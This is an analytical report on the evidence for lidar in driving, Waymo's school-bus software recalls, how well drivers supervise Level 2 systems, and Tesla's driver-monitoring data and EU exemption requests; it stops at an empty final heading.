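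Lidar made almost no difference to a path planner tested on recordings of drives on European streets. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared TransFuser, which uses three front cameras and lidar, with its camera-only version. Over three seconds, the planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.95 metres with lidar and 0.94 metres without it. At night, the average difference was 1.03 metres with lidar and 1.09 metres without it.

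This is weak evidence that lidar adds nothing, because the planners also received the car's current speed and acceleration. Assuming that the car would keep its current velocity gave an error of 1.06 metres at night, about the same as either planner's error. The test also used recordings, so a bad plan never led the car into a worse situation.

There is less evidence on riders at night. *REOcc* (2025) shows a night scene in which a system with cameras and radar detects a motorcycle and pedestrians that are barely visible in the camera images, but one selected scene can't show how often this happens. No published study appears to compare miss rates for e-scooter riders at night with and without lidar or radar.

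*ObsDriveBench* (2026) tested AI models on questions about driving scenes in bad weather. Its results suggest that lidar and radar help more with measuring a street than with deciding what to do in it. Adding them raised one model's average score by 4.54 points on spatial questions, but by only 1.63 on questions about risks and decisions. Two other models showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

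### Waymo's school-bus violations

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's driverless cars, which carry lidar and radar, repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December 2025.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo says that the sensors remained fully working and that no collisions resulted. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault.

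Better distance measurements would not have corrected that decision, but they could have helped the software brake if a child had stepped in front of the car, even after it misapplied the rule. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport-accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. The car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, so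 this was partly a human failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to review whether the remedy had worked. A News reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established why the later violations happened, so the original software fault may not explain them all.

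Two other Waymo recalls also involved driving decisions. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes a car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that cars entered motorway construction zones because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Seven of them drove between the cones marking a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Failing to recognise a construction zone is partly a perception error, but lidar can locate every cone without establishing that the cones mark a closed lane.

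### Why comparing the Tesla and Waymo fleets does not settle the dispute

Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates doesn't show how much lidar helps, because the two companies' cars also operate under different conditions. Waymo's cars drive within limited areas that the company expands gradually, while Tesla owners can use FSD (Supervised) on roads Tesla has never tested. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from risky places. After the flood incident, it changed its maps and added weather restrictions the same day.

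Waymo and Tesla also train different software on different data. Waymo's cars can request help from remote workers, and Tesla's crash rate partly reflects corrections by its drivers. Waymo's limited service area may also make its sensors look better than they are.

Tesla's camera-only robotaxis in Austin offer a closer comparison because Waymo operates in the same city. But the two companies' service areas and software differ, and Tesla began with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Comparing Teslas from before and after 2021 has a similar problem because Tesla kept changing its software as it removed radar.

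A fair test would fit the same cars with cameras, radar and lidar, train one version of the software on data from all three and another on camera data alone, and run both versions on the same streets by day and night. Covering the lidar on a car whose software was trained with it would not be enough, because that software would have learned to depend on lidar data.

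## How well people supervise a system that is usually right

The driver of a Level 2 car has to catch the errors the system still makes, whatever sensors it uses. This takes more than looking at the road. In one test-track experiment, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object while looking at it, and nearly all of them said they had expected the car to deal with it.

### The steps of catching an error

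Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 40 km/h and a cyclist comes out of a side street. The driver has to look at the cyclist, notice that their paths will cross, judge that the car will not slow down by itself, decide whether to brake or steer, and then move a foot or a hand. If the driver fails at any of these steps, the system's error goes uncorrected.

Someone driving manually knows that the car will not slow down until they brake, so noticing the cyclist is reason enough to act. A supervising driver has to predict whether the software will brake, and for most of the approach the car holds its speed whether it is about to brake or has failed to detect the cyclist.

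If the screen does not show the cyclist, the software may have missed them, but the driver has to look away from the street to check. Relying on experience is more convenient, but a driver whose car is usually right will nearly always expect it to brake.

### How much time the driver has

How long can a driver wait to see whether the car brakes? Suppose the car normally slows at 3 metres per second squared for a stationary hazard, and the hardest possible stop is 7. The distance needed to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The car should therefore begin braking v²/6 metres from the hazard, and the last possible stop begins v²/14 metres from it. The time between these two points is:

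**time available = v × (1/6 − 1/14)**

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second. The last column of the table shows what happens if the driver starts braking hard 1.5 seconds after the car should have begun.

| Speed | Car should begin braking at | Last possible stop begins at | Time available | Impact speed after a 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.1 m | 2.2 m | 0.5 s | 20 km/h |
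| 30 km/h | 11.6 m | 5.0 m | 0.8 s | 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 32.2 m | 13.8 m | 1.3 s | 21 km/h |

A delay of 1.5 seconds is realistic. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports steering reaction times of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds among 32 drivers in a simulator when a Level 2 system reached its limits in a curve. The drivers spent part of that time returning their hands to the wheel. Braking is a different movement, but a driver who took equally long at 30 km/h would reach the hazard before touching the pedal.

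The table seems to favour higher speeds only because a slower car can leave its normal braking until later. When a hazard appears at a fixed distance, lower speed gives the driver more time. If a cyclist pulls out 25 metres ahead, the driver has 2.4 seconds to start braking hard at 30 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h. A collision at 30 km/h also does less harm.

The time available also depends on how the car usually brakes. If it normally slows at 2 metres per second squared, the driver has 1.5 seconds at 30 km/h and 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h. A car that brakes early and gently is easier to supervise because the driver can see sooner that it has failed to brake.

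In a city, then, drivers must often act before the error is visible. They can hold a foot over the brake near a crossing, or slow down before they know whether the car will. This caution leads to many needless interventions. On Tesla's fixed city routes, an average run had about 381 scored interactions and fewer than four failures. A driver who braked at every interaction would intervene about 100 times for each failure, and would in effect be driving the car. Drivers therefore have to know where the car is likely to fail and limit this caution to those places.

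Steering errors can leave even less time. In the curve, none of the 32 drivers kept the car out of the oncoming lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has 55 centimetres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, it crosses the line after about half a second, much less than any of the measured reaction times.

### Drivers who crashed while looking at the hazard

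Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle along a rural track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, so the car drove very reliably. The researchers had told the drivers that the system could not handle some objects in the lane and that drivers had to intervene whenever necessary.

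After half an hour, the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, a garbage bag for some drivers and a balloon made to look like a car for others. The test car did not brake or give a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, even though reminders during the drive had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel.

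In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video to time the actions of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

After the event, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. The table compares drivers who gave high ratings with those who gave low ones. Four others gave a middle rating, and none of them crashed.

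| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First visible surprise, median time before the object | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Began steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Braked | 1 | 4 |

The high-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time, because the object had briefly been visible from further away. The low-trust drivers then put their hands on the wheel more than a second earlier than the high-trust drivers and steered 0.8 seconds earlier. This suggests that the high-trust drivers lost time mainly in judging whether the car would act. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a related analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

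Attention still mattered. Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had also paid little visual attention to the road ahead in the preceding half hour.

The evidence linking trust to crashing is weaker than the table suggests, because the drivers gave their ratings after the event. Someone who had just hit a balloon car had an obvious reason to say they had expected their own car to stop. The drivers also knew they were in an experiment, with a test leader in the back seat. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers miss errors on public roads, but the experiment shows that a driver who looks attentive can still fail to act.

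The same delay could be worse on a city street. Most drivers who avoided the object did so by steering alone, and only six of the 55 braked. At 70 km/h, a driver has to start braking at least about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time, so the typical high-trust driver started steering when it was already too late to stop. The empty track gave them room to swerve. A driver with parked cars on one side and oncoming traffic on the other would have to brake earlier.

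Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that hands on the wheel might help more when the car itself steers wrongly, such as by drifting towards oncoming traffic, because the driver could resist the movement by reflex. The experiment did not test this.

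### Lost vigilance, over-trust and lack of practice

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reviews evidence that people are bad at vigilance (watching for something that rarely happens), even when they supervise automation for only short periods. Drivers reach for their phones or the entertainment system, and their minds wander on monotonous drives even when their eyes stay on the road. Once they lose track of the situation, they need time to understand it again, which a sudden failure may not allow.

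Drivers' habits can change within weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist with 29 drivers. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel while using the system than while driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more in the last two weeks than in the first two, while the third did it often from the start. Some of the gap between assisted and manual driving could be due to road conditions if drivers switched the system on mainly when the road was quiet.

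Over-trust means relying on the car for something it cannot do dependably. *Do you trust me?* reports that after a couple of hours on public roads, most participants let a car make a sudden evasive manoeuvre without intervening. The car was reacting to a hazard, so leaving it alone may have been sensible rather than a sign of over-trust, and the researchers did not measure trust with a questionnaire. Still, the result suggests that after little experience with a car, many people will let it continue in an emergency, which would be dangerous if it steered the wrong way.

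Errors can restore a driver's caution, and drivers of more reliable cars get fewer of these reminders. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, based on interviews with Tesla users, found that drivers were more willing to switch the system off after sudden hard braking. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after his car braked from 80 to about 40 mph for no apparent reason.

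A system that is usually right also gives drivers less practice at taking over. Volunteers using version 14 of FSD (Supervised) recorded one critical disengagement about every 3,100 km. At that rate, someone who drives 20 km a day would have to prevent a dangerous error about once every five months, and could face it with almost no recent experience of doing so. Manual driving skills may also fade if the car does nearly all the driving.

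The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) found that drivers' mental workload rose when they used Level 2 systems. This suggests that they may pay more attention than in manual driving, although other evidence points to falling attention. The researchers recorded brain activity and used a detection response task, in which people respond to repeated signals while driving. They tested drivers in five vehicle models before and after six to eight weeks of regular use.

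This is good evidence that supervision can take effort, but weaker evidence that drivers catch more errors. A higher workload could come from watching the road closely or from having to watch the car as well. The tests also took place on interstate highways around Salt Lake City, with participants who knew researchers were measuring them.

Few studies have compared drivers' attention in city traffic with the system on and off. Safe-D, a road-safety research programme, planned to compare drivers' glances on surface streets with Level 2 systems active and inactive, but had posted no results by July 2024.

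### When better software does not reduce crashes

Crash risk is the rate of errors that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene, multiplied by the share of those errors the driver misses. The effect of declining attention therefore depends on how quickly the car improves. Suppose a car makes 20 such errors every 100,000 km and its driver misses 2% of them. An update then reduces the errors fivefold, roughly the improvement that volunteers recorded between versions 13 and 14. The table shows the crash risk if the driver also becomes less attentive. All the figures are invented except the 28%, which comes from the test track and is a pessimistic case.

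| Errors per 100,000 km | Share missed | Crashes per 100,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 28% | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.4 |

The better car crashes as often as the old one if the driver starts to miss 10% of errors, and almost three times as often if the driver misses 28%. But a driver can't miss more than 100% of errors, so software that improves enough will reduce the risk however badly the driver supervises. In this example, a fiftyfold improvement would make up for a driver who caught nothing. The most dangerous period may come before that, when the car is good enough that the driver pays less attention but still makes errors that only the driver can correct.

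No published study appears to measure the share of FSD (Supervised)'s errors that drivers miss on city streets. This share is hard to measure because an experiment could not safely leave real errors uncorrected, and harmless errors that drivers miss often go unrecorded. It is therefore unknown whether worse supervision has offset any of the improvement in Tesla's software.

### Silent failures on a simulated city route

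Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six failures each on a simulated city route. The system never asked the driver to take over. In one failure, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. In others, a parked car pulled out or the driver's own car drove towards roadworks.

In 32 of the 218 events, about 15%, the driver did not take over. On average, drivers took over 1.1 seconds before the car would have reached the hazard, but the times varied widely. To stop in time, a car must be braking at full strength 1.0 seconds before impact at 50 km/h, or 0.6 seconds before impact at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, an average takeover would therefore have left the driver about 0.1 seconds to reach full braking.

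The success rate of about 85% also overstates how well the drivers did. The simulator counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. It then skipped the rest of the event, so the study doesn't show how many of these drivers would have avoided the collision.

Supervision is also harder in ordinary driving than in the study, because drivers have less reason to expect a failure. The participants had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six in one drive, whereas an owner's car might fail dangerously only twice a year.

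Drivers took over about a second later when the hazard was initially hidden than when it was in plain view. They also took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, even though they trusted the system less at night. Distrusting the system is only limited help when a driver cannot see the hazard. The night-time drivers also rated their own awareness of the situation lower.

### Displays that show what the car detects and plans

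Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better display would help drivers catch these failures. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected, projected over the road ahead. A second group saw a green line marking the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. When the system failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both.

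Showing only the boxes gave drivers better awareness of the situation than showing nothing or showing both the boxes and the path. Showing the path, with or without the boxes, increased trust. More trust may not help when the car is about to hit someone, so a display that drivers like does not necessarily help them supervise.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The results fit an indirect effect, in which a display improved awareness and drivers with better awareness took over more often. Each display group had only 12 drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate direct effect. Drivers also rated their own awareness after each event, so the outcome of the event may have influenced their ratings.

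Teslas show nearby road users and the planned path on a screen inside the car. To notice that the system has missed a cyclist, the driver has to compare the screen with the street, which takes time and means looking away from the road. The results for boxes projected over the road may therefore not apply to Tesla's display.

### Steering together or taking turns

How a car responds to the driver's hands may also matter. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied 24 drivers on a rural road in a virtual-reality simulator. The car travelled at 50 km/h, and the drivers could steer but not brake. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist while overtaking, as though it had failed to detect them.

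The drivers used two kinds of steering. With shared control, the driver and the system turned the wheel together. The driver could feel the system's force on the wheel, and the system could sense the driver's. With traded control, steering passed to the driver when they applied enough force and returned to the system once they had eased off for more than a second. Drivers reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist with shared control than with traded control.

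Tesla's system is closer to traded control, because it switches off when the driver steers. The experiment gives some support for a more gradual design, but the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently for the two modes, which could explain part of the difference. They also warned the drivers that the system might cause collisions, so the result is weak evidence of how someone who has grown used to a reliable car would react.

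Higher ratings of being in control were associated with longer reaction times, which the researchers had not expected. A driver's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they will respond.

Drivers can also know something is wrong but be unable to correct it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* includes a test of phantom braking, in which an automatic emergency brake stops the car for no reason. Pressing the accelerator should have overridden the brake, but 25 of the 32 drivers did not manage to override it. Half of the group had received information about the system like that in a car's manual.

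### Takeovers on real roads

The largest set of real takeovers comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). It contains 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers, mostly in North America. Some of the cars used openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and the rest used their manufacturers' systems. The recordings include both urban and faster roads.

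For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was following another vehicle or staying in its lane. They left out those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light or stop sign. This makes the remaining events easier to compare, but it removes many of the errors that matter most in a city.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The driver's own braking or steering often switches the system off, and the typical gap was less than a tenth of a second, so this figure does not mean that drivers anticipated errors well in advance.

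Danger usually continued to grow after the takeover. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in when the system switched off, time to collision reached its lowest value after the takeover. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision stopped falling about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. This delay reflects how long the brakes took to change the situation and what the other vehicle did, not the driver's reaction time, because the driver was usually braking already.

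The calculation of the last point at which the car can still stop assumes that it reaches full braking at once. These recordings show that a real driver needs to start braking earlier. Half of the closing conflicts that could be followed took about two seconds or longer to resolve.

Most of these takeovers were not emergencies. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical ones. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. Some of these may have been silent perception failures, but the recordings do not show the cause.

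Drivers may judge whether the car will act by comparing its driving with what they would do themselves. Wang and Zhou used the recordings to model how people braked after taking over, then applied the model to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted a human driver would allow. However, adding this measure only slightly improved predictions of takeovers.

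Drivers can make that comparison more easily when following a car than when a scooter might leave its lane. The comparison also fails if they have come to accept the car's later braking as normal. The study covered 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended with the system switching off. It did not assess whether drivers were right to leave the car in control in the other approaches, so it cannot show how often they misjudged this.

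### Watching the traffic and the car

Interviews with Tesla drivers show what supervising such a system feels like. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users, 16 in the United States and one in Canada. They did so between March and July 2024, so the drivers' accounts concern older software. They recruited mainly through social media and personal referrals, and 15 of the 17 drivers reported usage of 90% or more.

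One driver said he had to be alert "in a different way" from normal driving, because he had to watch the traffic and also check the car for mistakes. He compared it to having "almost 2 sets of drivers". Another called it babysitting. A military officer with experience monitoring aircraft systems said he was always looking for the car to make a mistake.

Drivers who understood that they had to supervise the system did not always do so. The driver who described two sets of drivers also said he had once fallen asleep on the highway and missed a few seconds. Another said he could "zone out" during long drives and forget that he was driving. A third felt nervous when he returned to manual driving. These accounts show that lapses in attention happen but not how often, since people can report only the ones they notice and are willing to admit.

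Drivers sometimes came to trust the system in the wrong conditions because it had performed well in them. One driver praised the car for driving perfectly through a storm when he could barely see through the windscreen. A driver who cannot see the road cannot check whether the car is right, and cameras are also most likely to miss something in poor visibility. A successful drive like this may encourage the driver to continue the next time instead of slowing down or stopping.

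The drivers also described the car making up for their own mistakes. One said it had detected a fast cyclist he had missed, and another said it often slowed for pedestrians before she had seen them. The crash risk calculation leaves out these benefits because it includes only the car's errors. A car and driver that make different mistakes can be safer together than either alone, as long as each still corrects the other.

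### How experienced drivers adapt

Experienced users learn where the system tends to fail. In the interviews by Mukherjee and colleagues, one driver said he usually knew what the car would do. Others had learned to recognise lane markings or junction layouts that gave it trouble. Drivers also watched videos and read posts by other owners, which let them prepare for some faults they had not yet experienced.

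This knowledge helps with the hardest step of supervision. A driver who knows that the car drifts at a particular bridge can put their hands on the wheel or switch the system off beforehand, rather than wait to see whether it will steer correctly. One driver said that takeovers became less frightening after the first few, and another sometimes drove manually "just to stay sharp".

Several drivers reduced the risk by choosing where to use the system. One limited it to traffic jams and road trips, another to a stretch of road where he knew it worked well, and a third avoided city streets because the car made more bad decisions there. These choices are sensible, but they gave the drivers less practice supervising the system in dense traffic. If newer software leads them to use it in the city, what they learned on highways may not prepare them.

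Drivers learn best about faults that occur often. If the car fails at a junction one time in four, a driver who passes through ten times has only about a 6% chance of never seeing it fail. One interviewee described a much rarer fault. At junctions he had driven through "a hundred times", the car behaved the same way 98 times and then suddenly did something different. With a 2% failure rate, a commuter who passes through twice each working day has a 36% chance of seeing no failure in five weeks. A commuter who has seen none by then may reasonably think the junction is safe.

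A software update can also make a driver's knowledge of the system outdated, by fixing a familiar fault or introducing a new one. One of the drivers said that after each update he had to rebuild his trust in the car and relearn what it could and could not do.

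## Driver monitoring and the conditions of approval

Regulators rely on driver monitoring to keep people supervising a car that usually drives correctly. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, wrote in June 2026 that "continuous and strict monitoring of the driver" makes Tesla's system at least as safe as other driver assistance. That reasoning holds only if the monitoring can detect when a driver has stopped supervising.

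### How the car estimates attention

Tesla says the neural network behind its cabin camera combines eye direction, head posture and other inputs to estimate where the driver is looking, such as at the road ahead, a side mirror, a window or the screen. In the company's studies, it makes this estimate ten times a second. The steering-wheel sensor can detect a hand that pulls slightly on the wheel but may not detect one that only rests there.

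A short glance at a mirror should not trigger a warning. If the driver looks away for longer, the car issues an eyes-on-road request and can also issue a hands-on request. The warnings escalate before the forced slowdown, in stages that depend on the driving situation and the driver's behaviour. The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026) quotes a Dutch owner who calls the monitoring "strict, but supple". He says picking up a phone or wearing a hat with a low visor triggers warnings and eventually switches the system off.

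Warnings usually come too late to help with an error already under way. If a car travelling at 50 km/h warns the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, it has covered 42 metres by then, and the driver still has to look up and understand the street. In the earlier braking example, a driver at that speed had 1.3 seconds between the moment the car should have braked and the last moment when braking could still stop it in time. Warnings in a city therefore have to work mainly by discouraging drivers from looking away.

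The forced slowdown is also too gradual to prevent most collisions. A car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop. This helps when a driver has fallen asleep or become ill, but it does little to protect a cyclist 20 metres ahead.

### What a cabin camera cannot measure

Gaze estimates are accurate enough to show whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in their lap, but distinguishing between two objects in the street is much harder. A 5-degree error shifts the estimated point of gaze by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres, so the software might be unable to tell whether the driver is looking at a cyclist or at the van next to the cyclist.

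Drivers also sometimes need to look away from the road ahead. A driver who checks for a cyclist before a right turn moves their head much like one who turns to talk to a passenger. A monitor that warns sooner will catch more distraction but will also interrupt some useful checks.

Even a perfect measurement of where a driver is looking would not show whether the driver had understood the scene. In the test-track experiments near Gothenburg, a gaze monitor would have classified nearly all the drivers who crashed as attentive. The experiments did not compare drivers with and without reminders to watch the road, so the reminders may still have prevented some crashes.

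The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, graded the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems in March 2024. It rated 11 of them "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and the version of Full Self-Driving then available. Tesla's ratings are a weak guide to its current monitoring because they covered software from 2023. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, Tesla switched to camera-based monitoring in the United States in 2024.

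According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026), Tesla has also added a feature in version 14.3.9 that can switch FSD on when a frontal collision is imminent or the driver appears distracted. This could help someone driving manually, but it adds less when FSD is already on and has missed the hazard.

### Warnings before lane changes

Tesla's main evidence on driver attention comes from 513 million lane changes that the system made in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025. The company counted how many occurred within seven seconds after a warning.

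| Road | Lane changes | Any attention warning | Eyes-on-road request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 220 million | 2.16% | 0.57% |
| Other roads | 293 million | 2.81% | 0.62% |
| All | 513 million | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Tesla concludes that drivers "remain highly attentive" during these manoeuvres. But the 2.5% warning rate is less reassuring than it looks, because each check covers only the seven seconds before a lane change. If those seconds are typical of the whole drive, the rate corresponds to roughly one warning every five minutes. Cars changed lanes shortly after a warning about 13 million times in two months.

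The warning rate also depends on how long a driver must look away before the monitor warns. Suppose drivers look away for at least 2 seconds before 80 of 1,000 lane changes, and for at least 5 seconds before 10 of them. A monitor that warns after 5 seconds would have a warning rate of 1%, and one that warns after 2 seconds would have a rate of 8%, for the same driver behavior. To judge attention, outsiders would need to know how long drivers looked away rather than how many warnings they received.

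Tesla notes that the study used its North American monitoring, which is less strict than the European version. UA.News reports that Tesla has since relaxed its reminders in the United States, and that Elon Musk told shareholders the company would soon effectively allow texting while FSD is on. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states. If a monitor stops warning drivers who text, its warning rate falls even as their attention gets worse.

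### Mirror checks by Tesla's own drivers

Another study measured where drivers looked in the five seconds before the car crossed a lane line. It covered 28,307 lane changes in Tesla's European engineering cars, 16,013 of them with FSD (Supervised) on. Tesla counted a driver as having checked if the monitoring network detected at least one look at a side mirror, a side window, the rear-view mirror or the screen.

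With the system on, drivers checked before 92.4% of lane changes to the left and 91.8% of those to the right, compared with 90.7% and 81.4% when they drove manually. Comparing one group of professional drivers in both modes is a better design than comparing professionals with customers. The results are fair evidence that these drivers kept checking when the car took over the steering.

Tesla goes further and calls the result "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency". The company trains these drivers, and supervising the car is their job, so they are unlikely to show the habits that an owner might develop after a year of commuting. Tesla says it also submitted a document on demonstration drives by people who were not trained safety drivers, and that the results were consistent. Those drivers also had a reason to be especially careful, since they were showing the system to potential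 customers.

The definition of a check is also broad. A Tesla's screen shows the map and the music as well as surrounding traffic, and a look at any of them could count. So does a glance in the rear-view mirror, although it won't show a cyclist beside the rear door. Between 21% and 26% of drivers were already looking at one of these places at the start of the five seconds, before most of them could have been reacting to the coming manoeuvre.

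Drivers made no check in about 8% of the assisted lane changes in the study, or more than 1,200. Tesla does not say whether the adjacent lane was empty in those cases. A more useful study for city streets would record whether drivers looked towards a cyclist or scooter when one was present.

### Fatigue on highways

Tesla also compared how often its monitoring detected fatigue with FSD (Supervised) and in manual driving on North American highways in 2025. It recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with the system and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving. That is one event every 3,600 km with the system and one every 1,200 km without it, an incidence rate ratio of 0.33.

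Driving may well be less tiring when the car steers, but the way the detector works could also account for part of the difference. Tesla says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera and responds to "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include wandering within the lane, a tired driver produces fewer of them when the software is steering. Frequent attention warnings could also rouse drivers before they reach the threshold for a fatigue event.

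The study covers only 0.13% of the roughly 1.2 billion highway miles Tesla logged with FSD (Supervised) that year, and Tesla does not explain how it chose that sample. The study also does not control for time of day. The system would look worse than it is if drivers switch it on because they are tired, and better if they use it mainly on daytime trips.

None of this measures fatigue or inattention in city traffic, and a lower rate does not mean that the monitoring catches every sleeping driver. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked NHTSA whether the monitoring works. Films of 43 drivers can't show how often drivers fall asleep, but they are a good reason to ask how long a driver can sleep before the car responds.

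### Regulation 171 and Tesla's five requests

UN Regulation 171 sets conditions for when a Level 2 system may act by itself and when it must remind the driver. Tesla's system does not fully comply, so the company applied for an exemption under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which covers new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. The manufacturer must show an equivalent level of safety. One country can then grant provisional approval for its own territory, other countries can recognise it, and a committee of member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

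Tesla argues that its network plans by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which it considers incompatible with deterministic rules. This is only partly convincing, because a rule can limit how fast a car corners or when it may change lanes without specifying how the software reaches its decisions. Tesla's more practical argument is that the regulation stops the system from doing things that are useful and safe.

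The company asked for five exemptions.

| Request | What Tesla wants the system to do | Evidence Tesla cites, apart from its overall collision rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start manoeuvres and withhold hands-on requests on highways, if the camera can monitor the driver | Warnings before lane changes, highway fatigue |
| 2 | Do the same on all other roads | Warnings before lane changes, fixed city routes |
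| 3 | Start manoeuvres whatever the driver's detected state, even during a warning | Warnings before lane changes, mirror checks, highway fatigue |
| 4 | Corner harder than the regulation allows | Counts of hard cornering |
| 5 | Exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit traffic | Speed compared with surrounding cars |

When the system withholds hands-on requests, a driver who is watching the road can leave their hands in their lap without a reminder. Tesla can reasonably argue that watching the road matters more than holding the wheel, since requiring hands on the wheel made little difference to crashes in the Gothenburg experiments. The argument is weaker for narrow streets than for motorways, because a car that steers the wrong way on a narrow street can leave its lane almost at once.

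Tesla's data also do not test this exemption directly. In North America, more than three-quarters of the lane changes that followed a warning came after a hands-on request with no eyes-on-road request, so the drivers in that study were using a system that still issued hands-on requests in some situations. A direct test would compare how quickly similar drivers corrected the same software's errors with and without hands-on requests. Tesla's fatigue study instead compares assisted driving with manual driving.

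It is harder to justify letting the car start manoeuvres regardless of what the monitor detects about the driver. Suppose a driver is reading a message when the car is about to move into the left lane, where a scooter is approaching from behind. If the software has missed the scooter, only the driver can prevent a collision, and the monitor has detected that the driver is looking elsewhere. Staying in the lane until the driver looked up would avoid this risk with little inconvenience.

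Tesla cites the 2.5% figure in support of its request, but the figure also weakens the case for it. If warnings precede so few lane changes, delaying those few would barely affect the service. Blocking all of them could occasionally cause problems, for instance when a lane is about to end and the car would have to stop in it. An exception for such cases would be much narrower than the general permission Tesla requested.

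The cornering request matters less for safety in a city. A car taking a bend with a 20-metre radius at 30 km/h accelerates sideways at about 3.5 metres per second squared, and slowing to 28 km/h would reduce that to about Tesla's threshold of 3. Tesla says its system "already rarely exceeds" this threshold, but by its own count the system did so about once every 4.4 km off the highway in North America. Manual drivers did so more than twice as often.

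### The Dutch approval

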